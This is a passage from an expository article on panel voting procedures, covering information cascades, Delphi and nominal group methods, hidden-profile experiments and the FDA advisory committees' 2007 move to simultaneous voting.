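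Individual votes nevertheless became more accurate on average when people could see earlier ones, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. The cascade model predicts this split between individual and group accuracy. The institute also describes a second, online experiment in which 100 people answered each question in turn. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones, if the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 votes.

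These results limit how far an organizer can rely on the self-correction that Goeree and colleagues found. People have less reason to trust their own evidence against a run of votes when they don't know how good that evidence is, and organizations usually convene panels for difficult questions. Frey and van de Rijt cite experiments in which groups did better when members could revise their votes after seeing others' independent votes, but they argue that seeing others' votes harms the group when members haven't first voted independently.

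### Voters who care about the panel's decision

In the 1992 models and the urn experiments, each person wants her own choice to be right. A panel member may instead care only about whether the panel reaches the right decision. Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that the order of voting need not matter when such members vote strategically.

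The third member has seen two "unsafe" votes and has a "safe" signal. Her vote will affect the outcome only if the other eight split four to four. If the others all vote according to their own signals, such a split means that four signals favor each answer, and hers makes it five to four for "safe." She should therefore vote "safe," even though she thinks there is a 70% chance that the drug is unsafe. If every member reasons this way and expects the others to do so, all nine vote on their own signals and the panel is as accurate as in a simultaneous vote.

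Voting in turn can still produce a cascade. If the third member expects everyone after her to copy the leaders, her vote will not affect the result, so she has no reason to vote on her signal. Avoiding a cascade also requires members to vote publicly for an answer they think is probably wrong, because their votes would matter in a tie, even though a tie is unlikely.

Callander (2007), in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, considers voters who want the better option to win but also want to side with the winner. Even a weak preference for winning can bring the cascade back. Suppose the third member expects the six after her to vote on their own signals. Voting "safe" raises the chance of a correct decision by only about 5.6 percentage points, because her vote is unlikely to be decisive, but it lowers her chance of being on the winning side from 87% to 27%. If she values being on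 the winning side even a tenth as much as a correct decision, she will vote "unsafe" (own arithmetic). In a simultaneous vote the same preference would do less damage, because she would not know which side was ahead and her own signal would be her best guide to the winner.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added conditions with majority rule and with rewards for conformity. The conformity rewards were meant to resemble proceedings in which people have an incentive to make their reports agree with others'. Hung and Plott observed substantial information cascades when they rewarded conformity.

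Callander's assumption seems more realistic for most panels, since members often vote under their own names and some hope to serve again. But an organizer can choose a procedure without deciding which assumption is right. If members vote the way Dekel and Piccione's strategic voters can, the panel loses nothing by voting simultaneously. If they also want to be on the winning side, a simultaneous vote protects the panel from a cascade that voting in turn would make more likely.

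### What voting in turn can offer

A member who votes in turn can explain her vote, and the others may learn much more from the explanation than from the vote. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the signals behind them. Both groups behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, people who see only choices never recover, while those who see signals keep gathering evidence and eventually change their minds if they see enough contrary signals.

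Suppose the third member votes "unsafe" but adds that the liver tests in her own files looked normal. Her vote is uninformative, but her remark gives the fourth member a "safe" signal to weigh against the first two. If every member also reports their own evidence, the ninth can combine all nine signals and will be right 90.1% of the time.

This advantage comes from sharing evidence, so the panel can have it without voting in turn. Members can take turns describing what they found and then vote simultaneously. If they vote as they go, the early voters must decide before hearing most of the evidence. The ninth member may then be very well informed but still has only one vote out of nine.

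Choosing in turn also makes sense when there is no joint decision, as with doctors who each treat their own patients. Even then, Banerjee points out that people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices, because later people would learn more.

### If members have to vote in turn

Some organizations' rules or customs require a roll call. The best solution is to have every member write down her vote and hand it in before the first person speaks. The roll call is then only a reading of votes already submitted. If members may change their votes during the roll call, the organizer should record both the original and the changed vote.

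Collecting some votes blind helps even when it is impossible to collect them all that way. The majority of a nine-member panel is wrong 16.0% of the time if all nine vote in turn and 9.9% if all nine vote simultaneously. If five vote simultaneously and the other four then vote in turn, the majority is wrong 11.0% of the time. With three blind votes followed by six in turn, it is wrong 13.2% of the time (own arithmetic, with indifferent members following their own signals). Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the first few votes independent.

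A more familiar remedy is to let junior members speak first. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the most accurate signal votes first, and everyone knows it, the second voter follows her and a cascade starts after one vote. Even a tiny advantage can be enough, so a chair who votes first and is right 71% of the time would determine the votes of eight colleagues who are each right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first, so that later, better-informed people can break a mistaken cascade.

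They based the suggestion on theory and did not test it, and the benefit depends on how much better the chair is than the other members. The table shows how often a panel's majority is wrong if the other eight members are each right 70% of the time and follow their own signals when indifferent (own arithmetic).

| Chair's accuracy | Chair votes first | Chair votes last | Everyone votes simultaneously |
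|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 29% | 16% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 7% |

Moving the chair to the end helps a lot when she is only slightly better than her colleagues. When she is much better, it makes the panel worse, because the juniors have usually cast the five votes needed for a majority before her turn. She may still break the run, but she can't change the result. Breaking a cascade is more useful in the situation Bikhchandani and colleagues considered, where many more people have yet to decide.

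The comparison also depends on what indifferent members do. If indifferent juniors toss coins, the juniors' cascade is wrong about 25% of the time, and a chair who is right 80% of the time should vote first. Goeree and colleagues found that indifferent participants followed their own draw 85% of the time. At that rate, about 19% of cascades among people whose signals are right 70% of the time would be wrong (own arithmetic), which almost eliminates the advantage of putting such a chair last.

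A better reason to let juniors speak first, which the cascade model does not include, is that juniors who speak before the chair cannot defer to the chair's stated opinion or anchor on it. They may also mention evidence they would otherwise have withheld. This makes the custom more useful for sharing evidence than for casting votes. An organizer who adopts it for a roll call should still ask the chair for a written vote beforehand.

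New evidence can also interrupt a cascade. Because a cascade rests on only a few signals, one public finding can be enough to make the next person consult her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for sequences of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. The share of sequences that ended in the right cascade was 81% without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal per sequence, and 98% with an average of ten. On a panel of nine, a finding that arrives after the fifth matching vote can't change the majority unless earlier voters can vote again, so the organizer should reopen the vote.

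Whatever procedure a panel uses, the minutes should list the votes in the order members cast them. A reader who sees two "unsafe" votes followed by seven more can't tell how many of those seven members had their own evidence, and should give the result little more weight than the first two votes deserve.

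## Running the discussion after private first judgments

A blind ballot records what each member thinks, but it doesn't let her use what her colleagues know. For that, the members have to talk. A panel can hold a discussion and still keep a record of independent judgments if it works in this order:

1. The organizer fixes the question in writing.
2. Every member writes down a verdict, a confidence rating and reasons without seeing anyone else's.
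3. The organizer reveals the answers together.
4. The members discuss them.
5. Every member votes again in private.
6. The organizer keeps both tallies.

Two older procedures, the nominal group technique and the Delphi method, contain most of these steps, and researchers have compared both with ordinary discussion.

### Two established procedures

Delbecq and Van de Ven introduced the nominal group technique in 1971. The group is "nominal" because its members start as a group in name only, working alone in the same room. *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014), an online summary of a later experiment by the same two researchers, describes the first three steps below. The last step is a private vote.

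1. Members silently write down their own ideas or answers.
2. They read these out in turn, and someone writes each one where everybody can see it.
3. They discuss each item, mainly to make sure that everyone understands it.
4. Each member privately ranks the items, and the organizer pools the rankings.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for experts who do not meet. The experts communicate only through a facilitator.

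1. In the original form, the experts first say in their own words which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire.
2. Each expert answers the questionnaire alone.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range that contains the middle half.
4. The facilitator may ask experts whose answers fall outside that range to give their reasons, which the others read without a name attached.
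5. The experts answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, point out that Delphi studies often depart from this ideal. The facilitator usually writes the first questionnaire, seldom repeats it more than once or twice, and often asks for a single number without written justification. Without those reasons, participants get little feedback beyond other people's estimates, much as in the Zurich experiment.

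| | Nominal group technique | Delphi method |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Members write in the same room | Experts write separately |
| What members see before the final vote | Every item, and who read it out | A summary, sometimes with reasons |
| Talking | After all the items are on the list | None |
| Who knows whose first answer is whose | Everyone | Only the facilitator |
| Final answer | Pooled private rankings | Pooled answers from the last round |

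In a nominal group, a junior member writes down her idea before she hears the chair's, but she still has to read it aloud in front of him. In a Delphi study, she doesn't have to read it aloud, but she also can't ask the person who wrote a puzzling remark what it meant.

### How they compare with ordinary discussion

Van de Ven and Delbecq compared both procedures with ordinary discussion in 1974. Groups wrote a job description for dormitory counselors, and the researchers concluded that nominal groups were better at generating information and describing the different sides of a problem. Because a job description has no right answer, the result supports collecting ideas and reasons in silence but is little evidence about whether the final verdict will be correct.

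Studies of Delphi's accuracy gave mixed results. Gustafson, Shukla and colleagues (1973) asked people to judge the probability that a person of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. Delphi did no better than ordinary discussion or separate individuals, and people's second estimates, after feedback, were no better than their first and sometimes worse. By contrast, in RAND's own 1968 experiments, with students answering almanac questions, anonymous feedback tended to make the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate more often than not.

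Gustafson and colleagues also proposed the estimate-talk-estimate procedure, the core of the six steps above. *When oracles fail* compared it with Delphi and two other ways of combining probability forecasts. Combining several experts' forecasts was substantially better than relying on one expert, but the study found no evidence of a practical difference between the procedures.

Across the published comparisons, Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. There is no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. The counts don't measure how large the differences were, and the laboratory versions of Delphi varied widely.

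In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Delphi was more accurate than a face-to-face meeting on two of ten estimation questions and about as accurate on the other eight. Nominal groups and meetings differed only slightly, and neither was consistently more accurate. Delphi also did better than combining people's separate estimates, but nominal groups improved little on a simple average. Participants nevertheless rated personal communication more favorably than communication by computer, which matters to an organizer who needs experts to come back.

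The choice between these procedures therefore matters less than one might expect, at least for estimating quantities. If members know roughly the same things, the organizer can average their first answers and skip the meeting. Discussion can help more when each member knows something the others don't, although groups are bad at using such knowledge.

### Why discussion often adds so little

Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three, all equally important. Everyone knows all of B's strengths and one of A's, and each person also knows one more of A's strengths that the other two don't. Each person therefore sees three strengths for B and two for A, but if they pooled what they know, they would see that A is better by four to three.

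Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design, which presents a problem that no voting rule can solve. If these three people cast honest, procedurally independent votes in a blind ballot, they will all choose the worse candidate. In the 1985 study, 83% of groups chose the better candidate when every member had all the information, but groups typically choose the worse one when members hold only parts of it.

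Part of the explanation is chance. If each person on a seven-member panel has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all seven know will come up 92% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time (own arithmetic). Members' concern for their reputations adds to this. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people judge one another more capable for mentioning things everybody already knows. Experts, leaders and high-status people need that approval less and bring up unshared information more often. So if a junior nurse is the only person who has noticed a fault, the panel may well never hear about it.

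Rewarding people for the right answer does not solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all members were given the same preferences and paid for choosing well, but the groups still picked the inferior option most of the time.

The chair's job is to draw out the facts that only some members hold, and she doesn't need to cut short discussion of the facts everyone knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the information to everyone and divided the rest among the members. Groups spent more time on the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise conclude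 that groups fail because they pool too little information, and that the bias toward shared facts does not itself harm them.

It helps to write down everything that came up in the discussion and sort it by option. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who did this were more likely to identify both the best and the worst choice.

### Whether an early verdict makes people stubborn

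The most serious objection to a first ballot is that people who commit themselves early will defend their position. In a hidden profile, where first positions are usually wrong, this could prevent the discussion from correcting them.

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (2003), Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested how people decide when there is no social pressure and no information is withheld. Each participant received partial information about some job candidates, then read the transcript of a fictitious discussion that included every relevant fact. Hardly anyone solved the hidden profile. Participants rated facts that supported their first preference as better information than facts that contradicted it.

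This may have a cause other than pride. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people accept information that fits their view without much thought and examine contrary information more closely, so they find more weaknesses in it.

Faulmüller and colleagues then ran an experiment that helps show when a first ballot is dangerous. Students chose among three candidates for a professorship. Together, the 45 available facts favored candidate A, but each of three partial lists of them made candidate B look best. The table shows how often people chose A.

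| Procedure | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read one partial list, record a preference, then read the other two | 25% of individuals |
| Read all three partial lists at once, with no preliminary choice | 78% of individuals |
| Read a complete list | 87% of individuals |
| Each read one partial list and record a preference, then discuss in threes | 7% of groups |
| Each read a complete list and record a preference, then discuss in threes | 100% of groups |

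The drop from 78% to 25% is weaker evidence against first ballots than it looks, because the people in the first row differed from those in the second in two ways. They wrote down a preference, and they read a misleading list before they saw anything else. Somebody who has read only evidence for B will probably favor B whether or not she fills in a form. The experiment had no group that read a partial list first and recorded nothing, so it can't show how much of the drop came from writing down a preference.

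The last row is more encouraging. These students also recorded a preference before the discussion, and all five of their groups chose correctly. Most of the students had been right from the start, so this was not a hard test of whether people can give up a mistaken vote. The result still suggests that an organizer should worry less about the ballot than about what members have read before voting.

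Announcing a preference is different from forming one. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) told some participants what the other group members supposedly preferred and did not tell the rest. Participants who weren't told were more likely to solve the hidden profile. Those who were told paid less attention to the information that followed, even when one of the others favored the right answer. The experiments also ruled out the explanation that people were bolstering their own positions, which the objection to first ballots depends on.

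A fourth experiment found the same effect in real meetings. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* that, among 60 groups of three students, those that began by announcing their preferences did far worse. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

Given these results, the organizer should change the third of the six steps by revealing the members' facts and reasons but keeping the verdicts sealed until the panel has gone through that material. Members will still have formed preferences, but they won't know that five of seven agree with them, which would make the matter look settled.

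In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that dissent improved decisions, while groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. An organizer who holds the ballots can use this finding without announcing anything. If all seven verdicts agree, she should allow more time to discuss the facts, because nobody at the table has a reason to look for contrary ones.

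### Several small discussions

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which discussion considerably improved a crowd's estimates. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people first worked alone to answer eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

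The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete records. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium.

A second chance to think does not explain this, because error fell by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. The groups also did not seem to be applying a simple formula. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven such formulas, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the real groups were more accurate than all of them. The students in the laboratory rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of what they had done, though people may describe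 their own behavior too favorably.

The number of groups mattered. Answers within each group moved closer together, as in the Zurich experiment, but the groups moved further apart, so errors shared within one group could cancel against another group's errors. With only one or two groups, this advantage disappeared, and the agreed answers were no more accurate than the average first answer of the same number of people. Most organizers have a single panel, so they can't expect the experiment's best-known result.

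A panel of nine could split into three groups of three to discuss the question, and then each member could vote privately. In Buenos Aires, private answers given after discussion were more accurate overall than the answers the groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. The average of five of these private answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everybody's first answers. Splitting has a drawback when members hold different facts, because a fact known to one person reaches only two others. The organizer can reduce this problem by circulating a written list of everyone's facts beforehand.

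The comparison probably overstates the benefit of discussion somewhat. Navajas and colleagues removed only very extreme answers before taking the arithmetic mean, and a median of the 1,400 first answers might have been more accurate. They also note that answers to general-knowledge questions are easy to judge and that their participants had no reason to vote strategically. On expert panels, answers are often harder to judge and members often do have reasons to vote strategically.

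Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, got a much less favorable result with a task closer to an expert panel's. Non-experts read a debate in which two AI systems argued for opposite answers to a question about science or technology, and decided which system was right. Some then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their individual answers were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterward.

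The difference probably lies in what people could tell each other. Carro's participants had all read the same debate, whereas one person in a group of five in Buenos Aires might have visited the Eiffel Tower. Before arranging a discussion, an organizer can ask whether any member is likely to know something the rest don't.

### Choices at each step

The organizer should word the question so that a later event or measurement could show who was right. If a hospital asks seven people whether a new drug pump is "good enough," some will consider safety and others the price, and their disagreement will mean little. The ballot can ask for both a yes-or-no answer, which is easy to count, and a probability, which shows whether a member is nearly certain or barely persuaded. Members should send any questions about the wording to the organizer in writing, since a question asked aloud can reveal the speaker's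 opinion.

Every member should receive the complete file before the first ballot. If specialists need to read different parts, it is better for them to exchange summaries of the facts before anyone votes. This makes their judgments somewhat less independent, because a summary can reflect its author's bias, but Faulmüller's results suggest that voting with only part of the information is worse.

The ballot can be short, but it needs a verdict, a confidence rating, the main reasons, and an answer to the question "What do you know about this that may not be in the file?" The question matters most because it gets unshared facts onto paper before anyone has to raise them in front of the chair. Confidence ratings are also worth collecting. In Carro's experiments, people's answers after reading a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more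 out of 100.

Revealing the verdicts immediately shows where members disagree, saves time and stops the first speaker from setting the direction. That may be good enough if the panel has only half an hour and everyone has read the same file. Otherwise the organizer should start with a list of the facts, sorted by the answer they support, and show all the verdicts at once when the panel has finished with the list.

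The chair can let people talk freely or go around the table. Free talk is better for testing arguments because members can interrupt and ask questions, but going around the table gives quiet members a turn. A sensible combination is to go around the table once for facts, with the chair speaking last, and then open the discussion. The chair can close it when another round produces no new fact or argument. She should also ask anyone who dismisses an item to say what is wrong with it, because *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) reports that even slight negativity can significantly change the final vote in a nominal group.

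Asking members to reach a consensus encourages them to work through their differences, but it also puts pressure on the last holdout to give in. The private answers in Buenos Aires were more accurate overall than the agreed ones, so a panel can aim for agreement during the discussion and still vote privately afterward. The second ballot should repeat the first ballot's questions and add one about what, if anything, changed the member's mind.

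Finally, the organizer should decide before the first ballot which tally counts, so that nobody can pick the more convenient one later. The second vote should normally decide the matter, because members cast it with more information. The organizer should record both tallies, as with numerical estimates. If votes changed even though the discussion produced no new facts or arguments, the first tally is the better guide.

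### Names on the ballots

An anonymous ballot protects members from pressure, as Asch's results with written answers suggest, and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. But anonymity makes it harder to question a member about her reasons, notice that she has a financial interest, or check her record later. Critics of the Delphi method have complained that it accepts snap judgments on complex issues, and people may take less care over an opinion that nobody can trace to them. Some public bodies rule out secret ballots, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for its advisory committees.

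The organizer can resolve much of this conflict by hiding names only from colleagues and only during the meeting, because that is when colleagues exert pressure. Members can sign their ballots, and the organizer can show the panel the facts and verdicts without names, then publish the names after the second vote. Signing may even help, since Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less after signing their first answers.

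This arrangement has two weaknesses. On a small panel, members may recognize each other from their reasons, for example if only one of them works nights or repairs the equipment. And if a member knows that both of her votes will appear under her name, she may stick to the first one to avoid looking inconsistent. The organizer can address the second problem by publishing the final votes with names but only the totals from the first vote, while keeping the signed first ballots on file to check members' track records. The public can then hold each member responsible for her final decision, and no one is penalized for changing her mind. None of the experiments above tested this compromise, so the case for it rests on reasoning about members' incentives.

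### A seven-member panel from first ballot to final vote

Suppose a hospital is considering 40 new pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins. The organizer asks seven people, "Within a year, will any of these pumps stop for more than ten minutes before staff notice?" The pumps keep a log, so the hospital can check the answer later. All seven receive the same file, which contains reassuring test results from the manufacturer.

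Each member writes down yes or no, the probability of such a failure, and any facts that may be missing from the file. Five say no and two say yes, with a median probability of 30%. Without announcing these results, the organizer lists the facts from the ballots, including two that each came from a single member. The engineer has seen the batteries in an earlier model go flat without warning. The night nurse tried the pump and could not hear its alarm through a closed door.

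Only one member had known each fact, so neither had worried the others. During the discussion, the ward doctor points out that the two facts should be considered together, because a flat battery is much more dangerous if nobody hears the alarm. The organizer then reveals the first verdicts without names, and the members talk for another ten minutes and vote again.

| Member | First ballot | Second ballot | Reason given for the change |
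|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | No, 20% | No, 40% | Battery fault |
| Surgeon | No, 15% | No, 20% | Alarm, but staff check often |
| Ward doctor | No, 30% | Yes, 60% | Battery and alarm together |
| Day nurse | No, 35% | Yes, 70% | Battery and alarm together |
| Pharmacist | No, 25% | Yes, 65% | "The others seemed worried" |
| Night nurse | Yes, 60% | Yes, 80% | Battery fault |
| Engineer | Yes, 70% | Yes, 85% | Alarm |

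The vote is now five to two for yes, and the median probability is 65%. Pressure from the original majority can't explain the reversal, because the panel moved toward the minority's answer. Most members also name a fact that was new to them. The pharmacist does not, so the organizer recounts using the pharmacist's first vote. The result is still yes, by four to three.

A different record would have given her reason to doubt the result. Each step has its own warning signs:

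| Step | Sign that it failed | What the organizer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Some members' reasons concern safety and others' the price | Reword the question and repeat the first ballot |
| First ballot | Several ballots share a phrase that is not in the file | Ask whether members conferred, and count those ballots as one source |
| Reveal | Members discuss who is winning | Return to the list of facts |
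| Discussion | Nobody mentions anything that only one member knew | Ask each member directly for one such fact |
| Second ballot | Votes move toward the chair or the majority, and nobody names a reason | Rely on the first tally |
| Record | Someone has "corrected" a first ballot | Restore the original and note the change separately |

The organizer can report that the panel voted five to two against before the discussion and five to two in favor after it, name the two facts about the battery and the alarm that changed the panel's mind, and suggest that someone test the alarm behind a closed door. If the panel had instead moved to seven to nothing against without hearing those facts, the hospital would have received a unanimous verdict backed by no more evidence than the first ballot.

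## The FDA's change to simultaneous voting

In the summer of 2007, the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. The members were experts judging real drugs and medical devices. The FDA publishes full transcripts of their meetings, so researchers can compare how the committees talked and voted before and after the change.

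The FDA convenes an advisory committee when it finds the evidence on a product hard to judge or expects controversy. The standard committee has 11 members (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*), and the FDA often adds temporary members who know the disease. Members read briefing papers from the FDA and the manufacturer, then spend most of a day hearing presentations, asking questions and debating. They vote yes, no or abstain on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote doesn't bind the FDA, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Chan and Markou) reports that the agency follows 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones. Some of that difference probably arises because unanimous cases are clearer, but the FDA still notices when a committee is unanimous.

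### What changed, and when

Under the old procedure, the chair picked one member to start, and the members then spoke in turn, each giving their name, their vote and often a reason. The last member to vote had already heard every other vote and any reasons given for it.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends the new procedure but does not make it legally binding. The chair first tries to draw out every member's views. The members then vote at the same time, for example by raising hands, holding up cards or writing on ballots, with no discussion during the vote. Shortly afterward, someone reads each member's name and vote aloud for the public record, and members may explain their votes.

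Urfalino and Costa say that the new procedure took effect on July 30, 2007, while Chan and Markou, who checked the transcripts, say August 1. The FDA issued draft guidance in November 2007 and the final version in August 2008. The summer of 2007 is the right cutoff for comparing votes before and after the reform, because the committees had already voted simultaneously for a year when the final guidance came out.

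Committees adopted simultaneous voting unevenly at first. *Stand Up and Be Counted*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes committee members finding electronic voting devices at their seats in December 2007, but adds that not everyone seemed to have heard about the new procedure. Chan and Markou count 23 meetings after the change in which members voted by raising their hands, which lets a member hesitate for a second and look around the table.

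The FDA made the change mainly because of the risk of "momentum," meaning that early votes might sway later ones. It cited Banerjee's model of herding and Callander's model of voters who want to side with the winner. It also worried that a passionate audience could make this worse, and that a remark during a vote could influence people who hadn't voted yet or change what they thought the question meant.

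The reform also came amid public criticism. In February 2005, a committee had narrowly voted to keep the painkiller Bextra on the market and to allow a similar drug, Vioxx, to return. *The New York Times* then found that 10 of the 32 voters had financial ties to drug companies. Urfalino and Costa write that critics suspected committee members of conforming in ways that favored the industry, and that frequent unanimous votes strengthened this suspicion.

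### Why the votes are public

A secret ballot would also have kept members from copying one another's votes and protected them from criticism afterward. The FDA rejected it, saying that each opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert."

Urfalino and Costa suggest three further reasons, which they reconstructed from the committees' circumstances because the FDA never stated them. One concerns financial ties and relies on a distinction made by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A doctor who depends on a company for research contracts may fear losing them if she votes against its drug. A secret ballot protects her by hiding her vote from the company. But a doctor who owns shares in the company gains from approval whether or not anyone knows her vote, so secrecy would only make her bias harder to detect. The FDA and its critics were both thinking of bias like the shareholder's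 and wanted votes that the public could check.

The other two reasons are that the committees exist partly to show the public how experts reach their advice, and that secrecy fails whenever a vote is unanimous, since everyone then knows how each member voted. In Urfalino and Costa's sample, 45% of the votes before the reform were unanimous. They acknowledge that open voting may have produced some of that unanimity, which weakens the last reason.

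The FDA's procedure hides votes from colleagues only briefly, so a member who expects to cast the only no vote still faces most of the social pressure.

### What the case can test

The case compares two ways of voting among committee members who have already heard each other's opinions during hours of discussion. Neither procedure required them to record a judgment before that discussion, so the case can't show whether a blind round improves a panel's advice.

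The FDA might not welcome a blind first ballot. Urfalino and Costa report that the agency wants members to arrive undecided and would regard an opinion formed in advance as possible bias. An organizer in such a setting could hold the first ballot after members have heard the evidence presented but before they debate it.

Simultaneous voting also does not change the order of speaking. If a well-known cardiologist opens the discussion by calling a trial inadequate, everyone else hears her before speaking, and most can guess how she will vote.

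Votes on one question can also influence votes on the next. The meetings in Chan and Markou's sample averaged almost two voting questions, and members usually knew how their colleagues had voted on the first before they answered the second. This doesn't explain their findings, which held when they used only the first vote of each meeting. An organizer can easily avoid the problem by having the panel discuss all the questions, then collecting every answer before announcing any.

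### Fewer unanimous votes

Chan and Markou studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, in which committees voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the change and about 26% after it.

The committees and the products they judged also changed over those 18 years, so Chan and Markou adjusted for factors such as product type, meeting length, members' backgrounds and financial conflicts, and question wording. In the adjusted model, the probability of a unanimous vote fell from 0.445 to 0.321. That is about 12 percentage points, compared with 19 before adjustment, so other changes between the two periods seem to account for roughly a third of the raw difference (own arithmetic).

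Urfalino and Costa compared a smaller set of votes by six drug committees, from 2005 to 2009:

| Result of the vote | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 17 (45%) | 30 (36%) |
| At least 75% but not unanimous | 9 (24%) | 29 (35%) |
| Smaller majority | 12 (31%) | 24 (29%) |
| Total | 38 | 83 |

The fall in unanimity in this sample is too small to be conclusive, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time (own arithmetic). But the table helps explain the larger study's finding. The share of votes with a majority of at least 75%, including unanimous ones, hardly changed, while more of those votes had one or two dissenters.

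Some of those members may have abstained instead of voting against the majority. Chan and Markou count a vote as unanimous only if every member gives the same answer, so a single abstention breaks unanimity. In Urfalino and Costa's sample, abstentions rose from 0.5% of individual votes to 4.1%. If abstentions occurred at random, the chance that at least one of 12 members abstained would have risen from about 6% to about 40% (own arithmetic). But abstentions probably cluster on difficult questions, where the committee would have split anyway, so their effect on unanimity should be much smaller. Repeating the comparison without abstentions would still be useful.

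Urfalino and Costa offer a plausible reason for the increase. When members voted aloud, they could say "a barely yes" or "yes, but" and let the chair decide how to count it. Voting by button doesn't allow this, so a doubtful member has to choose a side or abstain.

Those qualified answers sometimes mattered. The official count on Vioxx in 2005 was 17 to 15 in favor, but four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four votes, the count would have been 13 to 15. A 2006 vote on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis split eight to seven. One member asked whether he could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no. Four others with nearly the same opinion said yes only for short-term use, and the chair counted them as yes.

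A simultaneous vote removes this confusion from the count, but it doesn't clarify the question. If several members want to answer "yes, but only for a few weeks," the organizer should find this out during the discussion and hold separate votes on short-term and long-term use.

### Copied votes or better discussion

The FDA expected simultaneous voting to stop members from following earlier votes. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord tried to measure how often members had done so, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Their model has two types of member. One relies only on her own evidence and what everyone knew at the start, while the other also considers the votes already cast. Members vote yes if they think the chance that "yes" is correct exceeds a threshold, which averaged 58%.

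The order of the votes under the old procedure helped to estimate how many members belonged to each type. Votes under the new procedure helped to estimate how accurate and cautious members were when they had no earlier votes to follow. About half of the members took earlier votes into account. The share was higher among temporary members than regular ones (55% against 38% in one version of the model), perhaps because temporary members had less experience of the committee's work.

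Newham and Midjord simulated each sequential vote with and without knowledge of the earlier votes, and that knowledge changed only about 9% of them. On a committee of 12, that is about one vote (own arithmetic), which could still turn an 11-to-1 result into a unanimous one.

In at least one of the transcripts, a member openly followed the others. In 2003, a committee voted on whether it could dismiss a safety concern about a lung drug called Ariflo. One member thought everyone should answer no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far," as long as there was follow-up. The committee recorded 12 yes votes.

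Urfalino and Costa also looked for members who changed their votes during or after a vote, and found 15 changes in five meetings. Ten occurred when a committee voted again on Bextra after a member objected to the number of abstentions. In the other four meetings, the changes followed comments by colleagues or a return to discussion. Urfalino and Costa conclude that the spoken comments mattered more than the votes, so ending oral voting was at least as important as ending voting in turn.

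That conclusion is reasonable for the changes they could see. But a transcript doesn't record the change when a member plans to vote no, then says yes after hearing six colleagues say yes. The small number of visible changes therefore doesn't show that copying was rare, and Newham and Midjord's estimate is better evidence of how common it was.

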